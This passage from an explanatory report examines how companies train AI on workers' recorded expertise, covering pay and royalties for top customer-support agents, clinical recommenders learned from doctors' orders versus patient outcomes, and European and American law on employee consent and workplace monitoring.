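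The bonuses could even work against a top agent. Managers thought the assistant may have raised performance pay, but said that companies commonly raise the targets when too many people reach them. If her conversations help novices reach the old target, she may face a higher one, and the assistant does little to help her reach it.

The researchers roughly calculated that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer hours of work. They could not tell whether the company cut jobs, and better support might also lead more customers to ask for help.

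Top agents did get something. Customers became more polite to agents at every level of skill, although the best saw the smallest improvement.

The company also has a longer-term problem. Top agents followed more of the suggestions over time, which could leave fewer original answers for training the next version. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline in the assistant during their study. *The AI Skill Trap*, an economic model of workers who rely on AI, treats worsening data as a harm that no individual has a reason to consider, because each agent saves time by accepting a suggestion and the worse training data affects everyone later.

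### What one agent's examples are worth

Suppose a company has 200 weak agents who each work 1,500 hours a year, and the assistant helps each of them resolve 0.5 more issues an hour, as it did for the least skilled fifth in the study. Together they would resolve 150,000 more issues a year, worth $600,000 at $4 each. Suppose also that half of this gain comes from the conversations of 20 top agents, and the rest from the language model, the company's documents and everyone else's chats. All these numbers except the 0.5 are invented, and the example leaves out the cost of the software.

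The top 20 agents together contribute $300,000 a year, so an equal split would give each of them $15,000. But the company may ask what it would lose if one of them, Ana, kept her chats out of the training data.

That depends on how much she knows that the others don't. Say the $300,000 comes from many small techniques of equal value, and each top agent knows any one of them with a probability of 0.3, independently of her colleagues. The company loses a technique only if Ana knows it and the other 19 don't, so her absence costs it, on average,

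$$\$300{,}000 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^{19} \approx \$103$$

With only four other top agents, the exponent falls from 19 to 4, and Ana's chats become more than 200 times as valuable:

| Ana's position | Yearly loss without her chats |
|---|---|
| One of 20 top agents with overlapping skills | About $100 |
| One of five top agents with overlapping skills | About $21,600 |
| The only source of a tenth of the value | $30,000 |

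The last case could arise if she were the only one who knew how to set up wage deductions for child support, one of the less common requests in the study.

If the company paid each of the 20 what it would lose without her, it would spend about $2,000 in total, less than 1 percent of the $300,000 they contribute together. It would lose the full $300,000 only if all 20 refused.

### Premiums and bonuses

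The simplest payment would be a wage premium for agents whose chats the developer gives extra weight. The company already has to identify its top performers to train the assistant, so it could pay them more per hour. But the premium would stop when an agent left, even though the assistant would still use what it learned from her.

The assistant in the study made no suggestions on topics with too little training data, so a company could pay agents a bonus for good answers on those topics. That would give Ana a reason to write a new solution even when she could get by with an old one. But the company would have to judge which answers deserved the bonus, and agents might start writing to please whoever judged them. One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that some contact centres already have skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. This at least makes training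 the AI a recognised part of the job.

### Royalties and the photographers who earn them

A royalty would pay Ana whenever the company used her skill, even after she left, but the company would have to trace the assistant's suggestions back to her. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, explain that whether it can do so depends on how the system stores her contribution. If the assistant looks up her answer in a library of approved examples, the company can keep her name attached and count the uses. If the model was trained on her answer, any estimate of her share is approximate and open to dispute. Estimating her share is harder still when the company trains a new model on the first one's output.

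Counting uses has its own bias, because answers to the most common questions would earn the most. A good password-reset answer that anyone could have written might earn more than Ana's answer about child support.

Royalties work better when a product contains one person's skill, as with the editing styles that Imagen sells. According to *Can you sell or distribute my editing profile without my permission?*, Imagen regards a profile trained on a photographer's edits as her intellectual property, and nobody else may use it without her consent. Photographers accepted into Imagen's Talents programme receive a percentage of the revenue from their profiles, though that page does not give the figure. According to *What are Talent AI Profiles?*, Imagen trains each of these profiles on at least 40,000 photos.

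Imagen also runs a shop where photographers sell AI profiles at prices they set. Imagen's *Buy an AI Profile from the Profile Shop or sellers* says that sellers get proceeds from each sale, but again doesn't state what share. Buyers need an active Imagen subscription to use a profile, so Imagen also earns from the editing that follows. In PetaPixel's *Imagen’s New AI Profile Shop Empowers Photographers of All Levels* (2025), an article Imagen paid for, the wedding photographer Chloe Ramirez calls selling her profile "a rewarding experience" that brings in passive income, but she doesn't say how much.

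So there is a working market in copied skill, in which the person copied consents and gets a share of the money. But it depends on conditions that Ana doesn't have. Customers choose Ramirez's style by name and can't get quite the same thing from someone else, whereas the software company's customers want their payroll fixed and never learn whose phrases they are reading. Even in photography, a buyer can train a purchased profile further on her own edits, and after enough of them it would be hard to say how much of the style was still Ramirez's.

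Aspen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Human Intellectual Autonomy and the Future of Work* raises another possibility, that a worker could own a stake in a system trained exclusively on that worker's data. A surgeon, for example, might retire on the returns. A customer support assistant trained on data from thousands of agents would not qualify, and the essay acknowledges that one person's contribution may be hard to measure.

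### Bargaining as a group

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) uses a formal model to reach a conclusion similar to that of Ana's example. (Danielle Li also worked on the customer support study.) If each worker owns her data and sells it separately, every sale makes the company less dependent on the other workers. In the extreme case where workers are identical and one person's data can fully replace another's, they receive none of the gains from the AI. They may end up worse off than if the AI had never existed, because their future wages fall.

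If the workers bargain as a group, the company can't play them off against each other. In the model, both the workers and the company then do better than they would without AI. Workers tend to prefer an individual right, however. In a survey that accompanied the model, 70 percent of respondents favoured a right to sell their own work data.

Cullen and colleagues do not discuss disagreements within the group, which could be serious here. Novices gain from an assistant that learns from the stars' conversations, so a union would have to decide whether Ana gets more than an equal share. The group also has less bargaining power if the company can get similar conversations elsewhere, for instance from a contractor's staff in another country. Actors have already bargained over AI through their American union, which in 2023 won a contract that stops studios from training AI avatars on film recordings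 without consent.

The broader idea of "data as labour" comes from debates about the internet. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argues that online platforms treat users' data as free, which gives people little incentive to produce good data and distributes the gains unequally. It suggests treating data at least partly as work. A few dominant buyers would resist this, so the change might need more competition, regulation or a "data labor movement". Contractors who record tasks by the hour are already paid for producing data. Support agents are a harder case, because they already receive a wage for the conversation that produces the data.

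### Whether wages already buy the work

An employer can reply that this wage is the payment. Ana talks to the company's customers on company time, and she probably learned much of her skill from its documents, managers and other agents. Nobody expects her to pay royalties to the colleague who trained her. The company also paid for the assistant and took the risk that it wouldn't work. Ekelhart and colleagues accept much of this argument. They describe workplace expertise as jointly produced and conclude that "no simple claim of individual ownership survives".

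The reply is strongest for an agent who knew about the training when she took the job and could ask for more money. It is weaker for someone who agreed to recordings for quality checks years before such an assistant existed, since her wage could hardly have included payment for something neither side expected. The company also gains something new, because it used to need Ana on the payroll to use her skill, as Cullen and colleagues point out, and now it can keep some of that skill after she leaves.

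An employer who owes a worker nothing may still have a practical reason to pay, because workers may withhold knowledge once they learn that AI can be trained on their work. Cullen and colleagues showed 1,039 American workers a short video about workplace AI. For some, the video explained that such systems can learn from records of employees' work. Those workers scored 35 percent higher on an index of unwillingness to share their knowledge with their employer. These were only stated intentions, but a later version of the study used real money. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that 41 percent of people who learned how AI uses such data turned down a $10 bonus for letting an AI train on their past survey answers, compared with 25 percent of the others.

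Credit and continued control, as well as pay, may persuade people to let an AI reuse their work. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 61 professionals do a simulated task from their field, such as negotiating a discount, and then decide whether their employer could reuse what they had produced. The professionals were less willing to allow reuse by an AI than by human colleagues. Those who did agree to AI use withheld their conversations more often than their finished work or written reasoning, which is a problem for anyone building a support assistant. Participants expected both credit and control to make them more willing to share with an AI, though some preferred to stay anonymous.

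*Creating AI Coworkers*, a trial registration by Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026), describes a large consulting firm's test of giving employees credit for training AI. The firm invited about 5,000 employees to train "AI coworkers" on what they know. Half of them can earn recognition, career advancement and intellectual property that they can take with them if they leave. Some also learn that the firm may merge similar AI coworkers and divide the credit in proportion to each person's contribution, which the firm would have to measure. The trial runs until July 2027.

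## Doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes

In the customer support study, the developer gave extra weight to the best agents' conversations, but nobody compared the result with an assistant trained with every agent's conversations weighted equally. Researchers at Stanford University ran a similar comparison with doctors. Medicine suits such a test because hospitals record both the doctor's decision and what later happened to the patient, whereas photo-editing software doesn't record whether the couple liked their picture.

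### What a hospital records

Most American doctors order tests, drugs and procedures through an electronic health record, the software that holds patients' files. Each order adds a time-stamped row to the patient's file, next to lab results and diagnoses. In *ClinicNet*, Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) turned 35 million such rows from Stanford's hospital into training data. They grouped drugs by active ingredient and ignored the dose, so a model could learn that a patient would probably get a certain painkiller but not how much of it.

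The same software keeps an audit log, which is closer to a full interaction trace. *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery* (Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson, 2026) explains that hospitals first kept these logs for security. In the paper's example, an emergency doctor opens a scan of a patient's blood vessels at 07:42, six minutes after a stroke alert. The log may record the time, the doctor's name and role, the patient, the scan and the workstation. She may have opened the scan routinely, or because the team's coordination had broken down. To tell which, a researcher has to check who else had opened the file and what stage the stroke protocol had reached.

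An order is easier to interpret than a click, because "chest X-ray" names a medical decision. It still leaves out the doctor's reason.

### "Doctors who ordered this also ordered"

Jonathan Chen and his colleagues at Stanford modelled OrderRex, their first program for recommending medical orders, on Amazon's product suggestions. They used a year of records from more than 18,000 patients, according to *OrderRex*, a plain-language account of the project from Atlas of Science. The program counted how often one item followed another, such as a chest X-ray within an hour of a heart tracing.

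Such counts can produce different suggestions depending on how the program ranks them. Suppose 90 of 100 pneumonia patients get a routine blood count and 40 get the antibiotic azithromycin. The blood count comes first if the program ranks orders by how likely they are. But if 90 percent of other patients also get a blood count, and only 2 percent get azithromycin, the odds ratios are

$$\text{blood count: } \frac{90/10}{90/10} = 1 \qquad \text{azithromycin: } \frac{40/60}{2/98} \approx 33$$

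The antibiotic is therefore much more characteristic of pneumonia. A doctor would probably order the blood count without help, so the second ranking may be more useful to her even if it predicts her next order less well.

The researchers tested OrderRex by giving it the first four hours of a patient's record and asking for the ten most likely orders in the next day. It did better than a list of the hospital's most common orders. Researchers compared later versions, including ClinicNet, with order sets, the templates that hospital committees write for situations such as a pneumonia admission. ClinicNet and the order sets each included a little under half of the orders that doctors went on to place, but 32 percent of ClinicNet's suggestions matched a real order, compared with 15 percent of those from order sets.

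These scores measure how closely a model imitates doctors. Wang, Sullivan and colleagues concede that doctors' orders are not a true gold standard, because doctors make mistakes, and that having experts check millions of decisions would be infeasible. An article in Atlas of Science raises the question of whether past practice represents "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob".

Clinical practice also changes quickly. Chen, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*, compared the orders most strongly associated with each diagnosis at Stanford in 2009 and 2012. For joint pain, the 2009 list included tests for arthritis, while the 2012 list included an intravenous opioid and laxatives for the constipation opioids cause. The researchers suspect that different medical teams had taken over these patients,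 so the change doesn't prove that care got worse. But a recommender trained on the 2012 records would have suggested opioids more readily than one trained on the 2009 records, whether or not they were the better treatment.

The newer records predicted doctors' behaviour better. When the system was trained on 2012 data, 37 percent of its top ten suggestions matched orders from 2013, compared with 30 percent when it was trained on 2009 data. Training on all four years was no better than training on 2012 alone.

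### The best doctors or all of them

*An evaluation of clinical order patterns* (Wang, Hom and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a recommender should learn only from doctors whose patients survive unusually often. It used hospital records from 2010 to 2013 and covered 1,822 clinicians.

Raw death rates would have been misleading. Suppose 10 percent of severe cases and 1 percent of mild cases die, whoever treats them. A doctor with 80 severe cases in every 100 patients will lose 8.2 percent of her patients, while an equally good colleague with 20 will lose 2.8 percent. The researchers therefore compared each clinician's 30-day death rate with the rate expected for those patients, and scored how unlikely the difference was to be due to chance. They placed 397 clinicians in a low-mortality group and 110 in a high-mortality group.

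They then matched patients with similar records, which gave them 1,046 patients of the low-mortality clinicians, 1,046 of the high-mortality clinicians and 5,230 of the whole "crowd" of clinicians. They trained a separate recommender on each set, and each one produced lists of orders for six common diagnoses, including pneumonia and chest pain. The researchers compared the lists with practice guidelines and with the care of patients who had done better than expected.

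Each score below is the chance that a list ranks an order that belongs on it above one that doesn't. Random ranking would score 0.5 and a perfect list 1.

| Source of the suggestions | Agreement with guidelines, by diagnosis | Agreement with care in cases that went well |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86–0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 0.79–0.84 | 0.87 |
| The hospital's order sets | 0.65–0.77 | 0.78 |

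Wang, Hom and colleagues concluded that learning from everyone was at least as robust as learning from a select group. They describe a trade-off in which a select group may have better habits but provides fewer examples, which makes a model's estimates noisier.

Despite this result, the low-mortality doctors may still have been better than the rest. The crowd had five times as many patients, which gave its recommender an advantage. Luck also affects which doctors have low mortality. A doctor of average skill who would be expected to lose five of 100 patients will lose two or fewer about 12 percent of the time. And matching can only account for recorded differences between patients.

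It is fairly clear, though, that a developer can do more harm than good by discarding most doctors' records to keep only those of the apparently best doctors. Giving the best doctors' records extra weight instead, as in customer support, avoids much of this harm.

Guidelines are an imperfect standard too, since up to 90 percent of their recommendations lack high-quality evidence, according to Atlas of Science. The study was also retrospective, so it could not test whether doctors who saw the crowd's suggestions would save more patients.

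Learning from many doctors reduces the effect of individual quirks. An unnecessary scan that one doctor in 50 orders out of habit will fall to the bottom of the list, but it will be near the top if most doctors order it.

### Too many heart tests and too few

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) looked for shared mistakes of this kind in 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital. The doctors had to decide whom to test for a blocked heart artery. They tested 2.9 percent of patients, either with a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion, or by threading an instrument into the arteries. Of those tested, 14.6 percent were then treated for a blockage.

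The researchers trained a model to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, using only information available when the patient arrived. They then applied it to visits it had not trained on.

The hospital's tests cost an average of $89,714 for each year of life gained, below the common limit of $150,000 for what is worth paying. The cost was $46,017 for the fifth of tested patients with the highest predicted risk and $1,352,466 for the fifth with the lowest. About 62 percent of tests cost more than the $150,000 limit. Doctors tested only 38.3 percent of all patients in the group with the highest predicted risk.

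Doctors might have had good reasons to leave the others untested, because they could see how ill a patient looked and hear what the patient said, and the model had neither kind of information. This objection was partly right, as doctors had been making good use of information that the model lacked. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied about ten times as many blockages among high-risk untested patients as doctors had found in all the patients they tested, which the researchers thought implausible. For patients who had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, the researchers added the tracing to the model, and the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients.

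The researchers therefore checked what happened to the untested patients. In the two highest-risk groups, about one in 110 untested patients, 8.3 percent had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. Under clinical guidelines, doctors should consider a test when that risk reaches 2 percent. Doctors who had recognised the danger but judged a patient too frail for treatment would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. Yet even among high-risk patients who got neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3 percent had a serious heart problem or died.

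Some shifts at the emergency desk led to more testing than others, and patients rarely know who will be on duty, so comparing shifts is close to an experiment. Overall, the higher-testing shifts had no clear effect on patients' health. But among the highest-risk fifth of patients, those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the lowest-testing ones. Comparing shifts largely avoids the problem that some doctors see sicker patients. But it assumes that the shifts affected long-term health only through testing, and it doesn't measure the effect of testing on patients whom no shift would have tested.

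An AI that copied these doctors perfectly would repeat both errors, recommending costly tests for patients who were very unlikely to benefit and leaving most of the high-risk group untested. It would still get a perfect score if it were judged on how well it imitated them. More data from similar doctors wouldn't help, because the errors are widespread. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found the same pattern in 4.4 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people.

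Telling doctors to test less wouldn't solve the problem either. Low-testing shifts tested fewer low-risk patients, but also fewer high-risk ones.

The copy would probably also learn to ignore useful information. The researchers built risk models of varying complexity, and the one that best matched doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain, so they tended to miss patients whose heart attacks looked like something else.

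### The radiologist's grade or the patient's pain

Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained their model to predict a test's result instead of a doctor's decision. They made a similar change in a study of knee pain with Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), which used X-rays and patients' questionnaire answers. None of the data came from recording how radiologists used software, but the study is still relevant to what an assistant should learn because it compares an expert's grade of a knee with the pain the patient reported in the same knee.

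Black patients in the study reported much more knee pain than other patients, a gap of 10.6 points on the questionnaire's scale. Their knees might have been more damaged, or the extra pain might have come from causes outside the knee, such as stress. Radiologists' standard measure of damage, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, seemed to support the second explanation. It accounted for only about 9 percent of the gap, which was still 9.7 points among patients with the same grade.

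The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict the pain each patient reported, and tested it on 1,295 other patients. Among patients with the same predicted pain, the gap fell to 6.1 points, so the model's measure accounted for 43 percent of the original gap (95 percent interval, 33 to 56). The X-rays contained signs related to pain that the grade missed. A model that copied the radiologists' grading perfectly would have accounted for only 9 percent.

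The grade comes from decades-old research on white British patients. The new model's results also depended on which patients it was trained on. It explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did when trained without any Black patients, and 4.9 times as much when trained on the same amount of more diverse data.

This could affect who gets a knee replacement. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that considers surgery for patients with both severe pain and severe damage. If the model measured the damage instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would double, from 11 to 22 percent. The researchers did not test whether those patients would benefit from surgery, and they could not identify which features of the X-rays the model used. The model also predicts an individual's pain poorly, explaining only 16 percent of the variation in pain between knees, compared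 with 10 percent for the grade.

Patients also care about things other than reducing pain. Surgery has risks, and intravenous opioids relieve joint pain quickly but can cause addiction. A model rewarded only for reducing pain this week might well recommend the opioid. In the knee study, Black patients were already more likely to take opioids and less likely to have knee surgery. Predicted pain is useful here for finding treatable damage, which is a narrower task than choosing the treatment.

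Other outcome measures have similar gaps. Thirty-day survival doesn't measure whether the patient can walk afterwards, and using cost per year of life requires someone to decide how much a year is worth. Whoever picks the outcome decides what counts as success, as Cursor did when it rewarded accepted suggestions.

### Nurses' worry as a warning

A model can predict patients' outcomes and still depend heavily on what doctors already think. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only administrative data, such as patients' demographics, admission information and charges for the first day's care. These models predicted deaths in hospital almost as well as published models that used full medical records.

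The charges are informative because doctors order more for patients they are worried about. A model can predict danger from a doctor's order for an urgent heart test, without seeing the result. The doctor may learn little from this prediction that she doesn't already suspect. It is also likely to fail for the patients who most need it, such as high-risk emergency patients whom nobody thought to test.

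The same signal can help others on the team. A nurse may notice that a patient is paler or slower to respond and start checking on him more often, before his vital signs change much. The CONCERN system estimates his risk from the pattern of these extra checks and notes, and shows doctors and nurses a green, yellow or red icon that it updates every hour. Sarah Rossetti, who led the work, described this as "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team", in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The system uses nurses' tacit judgement without putting it into words or imitating what they do next.

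*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in 74 units of four hospitals between 2020 and 2022. Half of the units, chosen at random, displayed the icons. In the analysis of 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death was 35.6 percent lower in those units. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55 percent with the icons and 0.95 percent without them, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

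Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of doctors' past results, but the size of the effect is less certain. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9 percent, perhaps because the warnings prompted staff to act. The analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious setback, so it would have left out patients who died after an unplanned transfer. The extra transfers could therefore explain part of the fall in deaths.

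CONCERN also depends on nurses charting as they do now. If a hospital told them to chart every patient on a fixed schedule, or software began to write their notes, the pattern of entries might no longer reflect their worry.

### Clinical systems in 2026

The Stanford order recommenders learned from records that end in 2014, and the heart-attack study's emergency visits end in 2015, so their accuracy scores are out of date. A newer model could predict the same orders more accurately, but only by imitating the same doctors more closely.

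Chen's group later developed a system for a more specific problem, suggesting which tests a child should have before seeing a hormone specialist (Ip, Prahalad and colleagues, 2022, *A Data-Driven Algorithm to Recommend Initial Clinical Workup for Outpatient Specialty Referral*). They used both past records and surveys of experts to develop and check it, and the surveys add a judgement that orders alone can't supply.

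Some hospitals now use models that warn staff when a patient may be in danger but leave the choice of treatment to them. In May 2025, Duke University's health system switched on a model that uses data refreshed every 20 minutes to estimate whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 12 hours. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, said in April 2026 that the model was spreading across the system after a year of checks on its predictions. Many other hospitals still rely on much simpler scores, according to *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026).

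Research on audit logs now includes models trained on hundreds of millions of actions in hospital software. Language models can predict a clinician's next action better than older methods, but they have done poorly at detecting when someone is working in the wrong patient's file. That fits the other evidence, since a mistaken click can look just like a normal one.

Eberhard and colleagues argue for training general models on whole logs. Such models could help with tasks from spotting deterioration to finding failed handovers between shifts. So far, researchers have mostly tested each model on its own hospital's data, which makes the results hard to compare. The logs could also reveal unequal care, such as staff responding more slowly to one group of patients than to others who are just as ill. But a model that can detect such a difference could also learn to reproduce it.

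An order recommender could be tested in the same kind of trial as CONCERN. A hospital would show the suggestions in randomly chosen units and compare patients' outcomes there with those in other units. It could also compare a version trained on doctors' orders with one trained on outcomes. This would be slower than checking predictions against old records, and the hospital would need to decide beforehand which outcomes mattered.

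Such a trial would also raise questions about consent and about other uses of the records. Review boards approved the CONCERN trial without requiring researchers to get each participant's consent. A hospital could use the same logs to judge how fast a nurse works or how often a doctor checks a file. Eberhard and colleagues say hospitals should treat any such scoring of individuals as high-risk and justify it separately.

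## The law on consent and on who owns recorded skill

An employer that wants to train AI on its staff's clicks usually has no review board to apply to, unlike the CONCERN researchers. In the European Union, it needs a legal ground for using each person's data, and an employee's consent is seldom a good one. In much of the United States, it needs to do little more than tell its staff. Ownership of the skill in the recordings is unsettled in both places.

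### Consent from an employee in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, including a log of one employee's clicks. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use such data. Consent is one, but it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must be able to refuse without suffering for it, and to withdraw consent as easily as she gave it.

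Few employees can refuse on those terms. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent* that an employee is likely to fear the consequences of saying no to her employer. The Board allows exceptions, such as when a film crew will be working in part of an office and anyone who doesn't want to appear gets an equivalent desk elsewhere. Consent is valid there because employees aren't penalised for refusing. The opt-in programme that Bosworth proposed at Meta in July might pass this test, especially if managers never learned who had declined.

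A freelance designer has no employer to pressure her when Adobe or Figma wants her data, so her consent could be freely given. But consent also requires an action. In *Planet49* (2019), a case about cookies, the EU's Court of Justice held that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not consent. A training setting that is on by default therefore needs another legal ground in Europe. AI providers often choose "legitimate interests", according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

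### What "legitimate interests" requires

This ground doesn't depend on the person's agreement. The company must have a lawful interest, the use of the data must be necessary for it, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh it. The company weighs these interests itself but must be able to defend the result to a regulator. The person can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

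If a company in Dublin installed a recorder like Meta's, its wish for a better AI agent would be a lawful interest. It would be harder to show that the recording was necessary, because volunteers doing staged tasks could teach an agent to use menus. The balance of interests would probably go against the company too, since the recorder would capture private messages and nobody could switch it off permanently. In its *Opinion 28/2024* on AI models, the Board accepts that legitimate interests can support training, and suggests that offering an unconditional opt-out beforehand would help a company's case.

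Information about health, religion or union membership needs a further justification, such as explicit consent. A program that takes screenshots all day will almost certainly collect some of it.

Regulators have punished less extensive recording. In December 2024, the French regulator, CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for monitoring that included software to measure inactivity and take regular screenshots of employees' computers. One of its concerns was that the screenshots could show personal emails or passwords. Scale AI also relies on legitimate interests as the legal ground for Outlier's screen monitoring, and noyb's October complaints may lead regulators to say more about what that ground covers.

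### Old recordings and new purposes

Many employers have years of recordings made for security or quality checks. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a company must collect data for a stated purpose and may not reuse it in a way incompatible with that purpose. To judge compatibility, the company must consider the link between the old and new purposes, the relationship in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect people, and any safeguards.

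A call centre might record its agents to check quality. Using a recording to coach the agent who made the call is close to that original purpose. Using it to train an assistant that could take over some of her work is much further away, and she could lose her job as a result. Removing names would help, but she still had little choice about being recorded.

In December 2024, the Court of Justice held that an employer's agreement with its staff's representatives on the use of employee data must still meet the GDPR's ordinary standards. The case concerned a German company that had copied employees' data into Workday, a personnel system, to test the software. The agreement allowed the company to transfer certain details, but it also transferred others, including salaries and tax numbers. In May 2025, Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded €200 to the employee who had sued, for his loss of control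 over the data. At that rate, a company with 1,000 affected employees would owe €200,000 if all of them sued, but few people would sue for €200.

### Works councils

German employees can elect a works council to represent them at their workplace. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Meta's promise not to use its recordings to assess performance would therefore not have removed the need for the council's agreement. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides, so a council can delay recording and bargain over its terms but may not be able to block it for good.

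This rule applies only if the employer has access to the data. In January 2024, Hamburg's labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there. By that reasoning, a works council might have no control over a tool maker that records employees but shows their employer nothing.

German courts have also ruled on keystroke recording. In a 2017 case, an employer told staff it would log the use of its systems, then installed software that recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The Federal Labour Court refused to let the employer use the results to justify dismissing a web developer. Telling staff about the recording was not enough, because the employer had no concrete suspicion of a crime or serious misconduct when it began recording.

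### Why Meta recorded only its US staff

Meta has not said that European law kept its recorder out of Europe. In a statement quoted in ICTbusiness' *Meta Employee Surveillance Program Raises GDPR Concerns in the EU*, Meta said that the tool was "for US-based personnel only" and that it was committed to complying with applicable laws, but gave no reason for the limit.

Commentators linked Meta's decision to limit the programme to one country to European law. The Daily Herald's *Meta tool to track employee mouse clicks on collision course* reports that rights groups told Reuters the programme could start a new European privacy fight. The inference is good, since compulsory recording would have been hard to justify under the GDPR, and works councils in German offices could have held it up. But the limit also excluded staff in countries with much weaker rules, so Meta may simply have wanted to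 start in one country.

*Why every click you make at work could now be training*, an academic's analysis published by RTÉ, argues that such a tool would count as "high-risk" in Ireland under the EU's AI Act from August 2026. That is doubtful, because the category covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers, and Meta said it was only collecting training data. The EU has also postponed deadlines in the Act, a change that KIberblick says took effect in July.

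Irish workers have firmer rights under the GDPR, as RTÉ explains. They can ask what an employer collects about them, why, and for how long. If someone complains, Ireland's regulator will ask for the employer's data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks. These rights could matter for messages that Irish employees sent to recorded American colleagues. If Meta relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis for using those messages, the senders should also have been able to object.

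### The EU's proposed change

The EU may soon make legitimate interests a more secure legal basis for AI training. On 21 October 2026, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that would add an article to the GDPR stating that companies may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that people would keep the right to object, and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. The Council also wants to keep the current definition of personal data, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Commission, which proposed the package, had wanted to narrow that definition.

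None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and then has to negotiate with the Council.

*EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (noyb, 2026) calls the plan "digital expropriation". *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. For employees, much depends on how regulators apply the balancing test after any change. If the new article only confirms that AI training can be a legitimate interest, an employer would still have to show that it needed to record everybody. If regulators decide that the article also establishes this need, employees would have little protection left except the right to object, and they may be as afraid to object as to refuse consent.

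### Notice in the United States

No general federal law requires an American employer to get consent before it records what employees do on its computers. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says in ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026) that anyone using a machine their employer issued should expect some monitoring.

Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor phone calls, email or internet use to tell new employees in writing, get their acknowledgement and post a notice at work. The fine is up to $500 for a first offence and $3,000 for a third. The notice only has to say that monitoring may happen at any time by any lawful means, so an employer can comply without mentioning AI.

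California's Consumer Privacy Act goes further, and has fully covered employees of larger companies since January 2023. They can ask what data an employer has collected about them, have errors corrected, request deletion and opt out of the sale of their data. The employer may use the data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to a purpose it has disclosed or a compatible one. But employees have no general right to refuse to have their data used to train AI, and the right to deletion has exceptions, including one for some internal uses that an employee would expect.

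Under the National Labor Relations Act, most private-sector employees may campaign together over working conditions whether or not they have a union, so the petition and flyers at Meta were probably protected for everyone except supervisors. A unionised employer usually has to bargain before it installs new surveillance. The National Labor Relations Board held in 1997 that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain over hidden cameras, and a screen recorder seems at least as intrusive. The Board's general counsel proposed tighter limits on electronic monitoring in a 2022 memo, but a successor withdrew the memo in February 2025.

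### Bills on training with workers' data

In 2026, California considered a bill, AB 2027, that would have barred employers from using a worker's personal information to train AI "to replicate, automate, or replace" a worker's job (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2027*, 2026). It also covered software vendors that wanted to train such systems for other customers. The penalty was up to $500 per violation, so an employer that recorded 10,000 workers would have faced up to $5 million if each worker counted as one violation.

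An earlier, stricter version of the bill allowed employers to collect and use workers' data only where strictly necessary to administer the employment relationship or meet specific obligations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 2027* (2026). The *AB 2027 Fact Sheet* (2026) from the CSDA, an association of local public agencies, warned that the bill could ban tools that make workers more productive without replacing anyone. The bill's author narrowed it in April. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee held it back on 14 May, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2027* (2026), so it did not become law.

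Even the narrower bill might have banned the kind of paid work that former bankers did for OpenAI, because it counted independent contractors as workers and the committee's summary lists no exception for people who agreed or were paid. But the bill took its definition of personal information from the state's privacy law, which excludes de-identified data, so an employer that de-identified its records thoroughly enough could still have used them for training.

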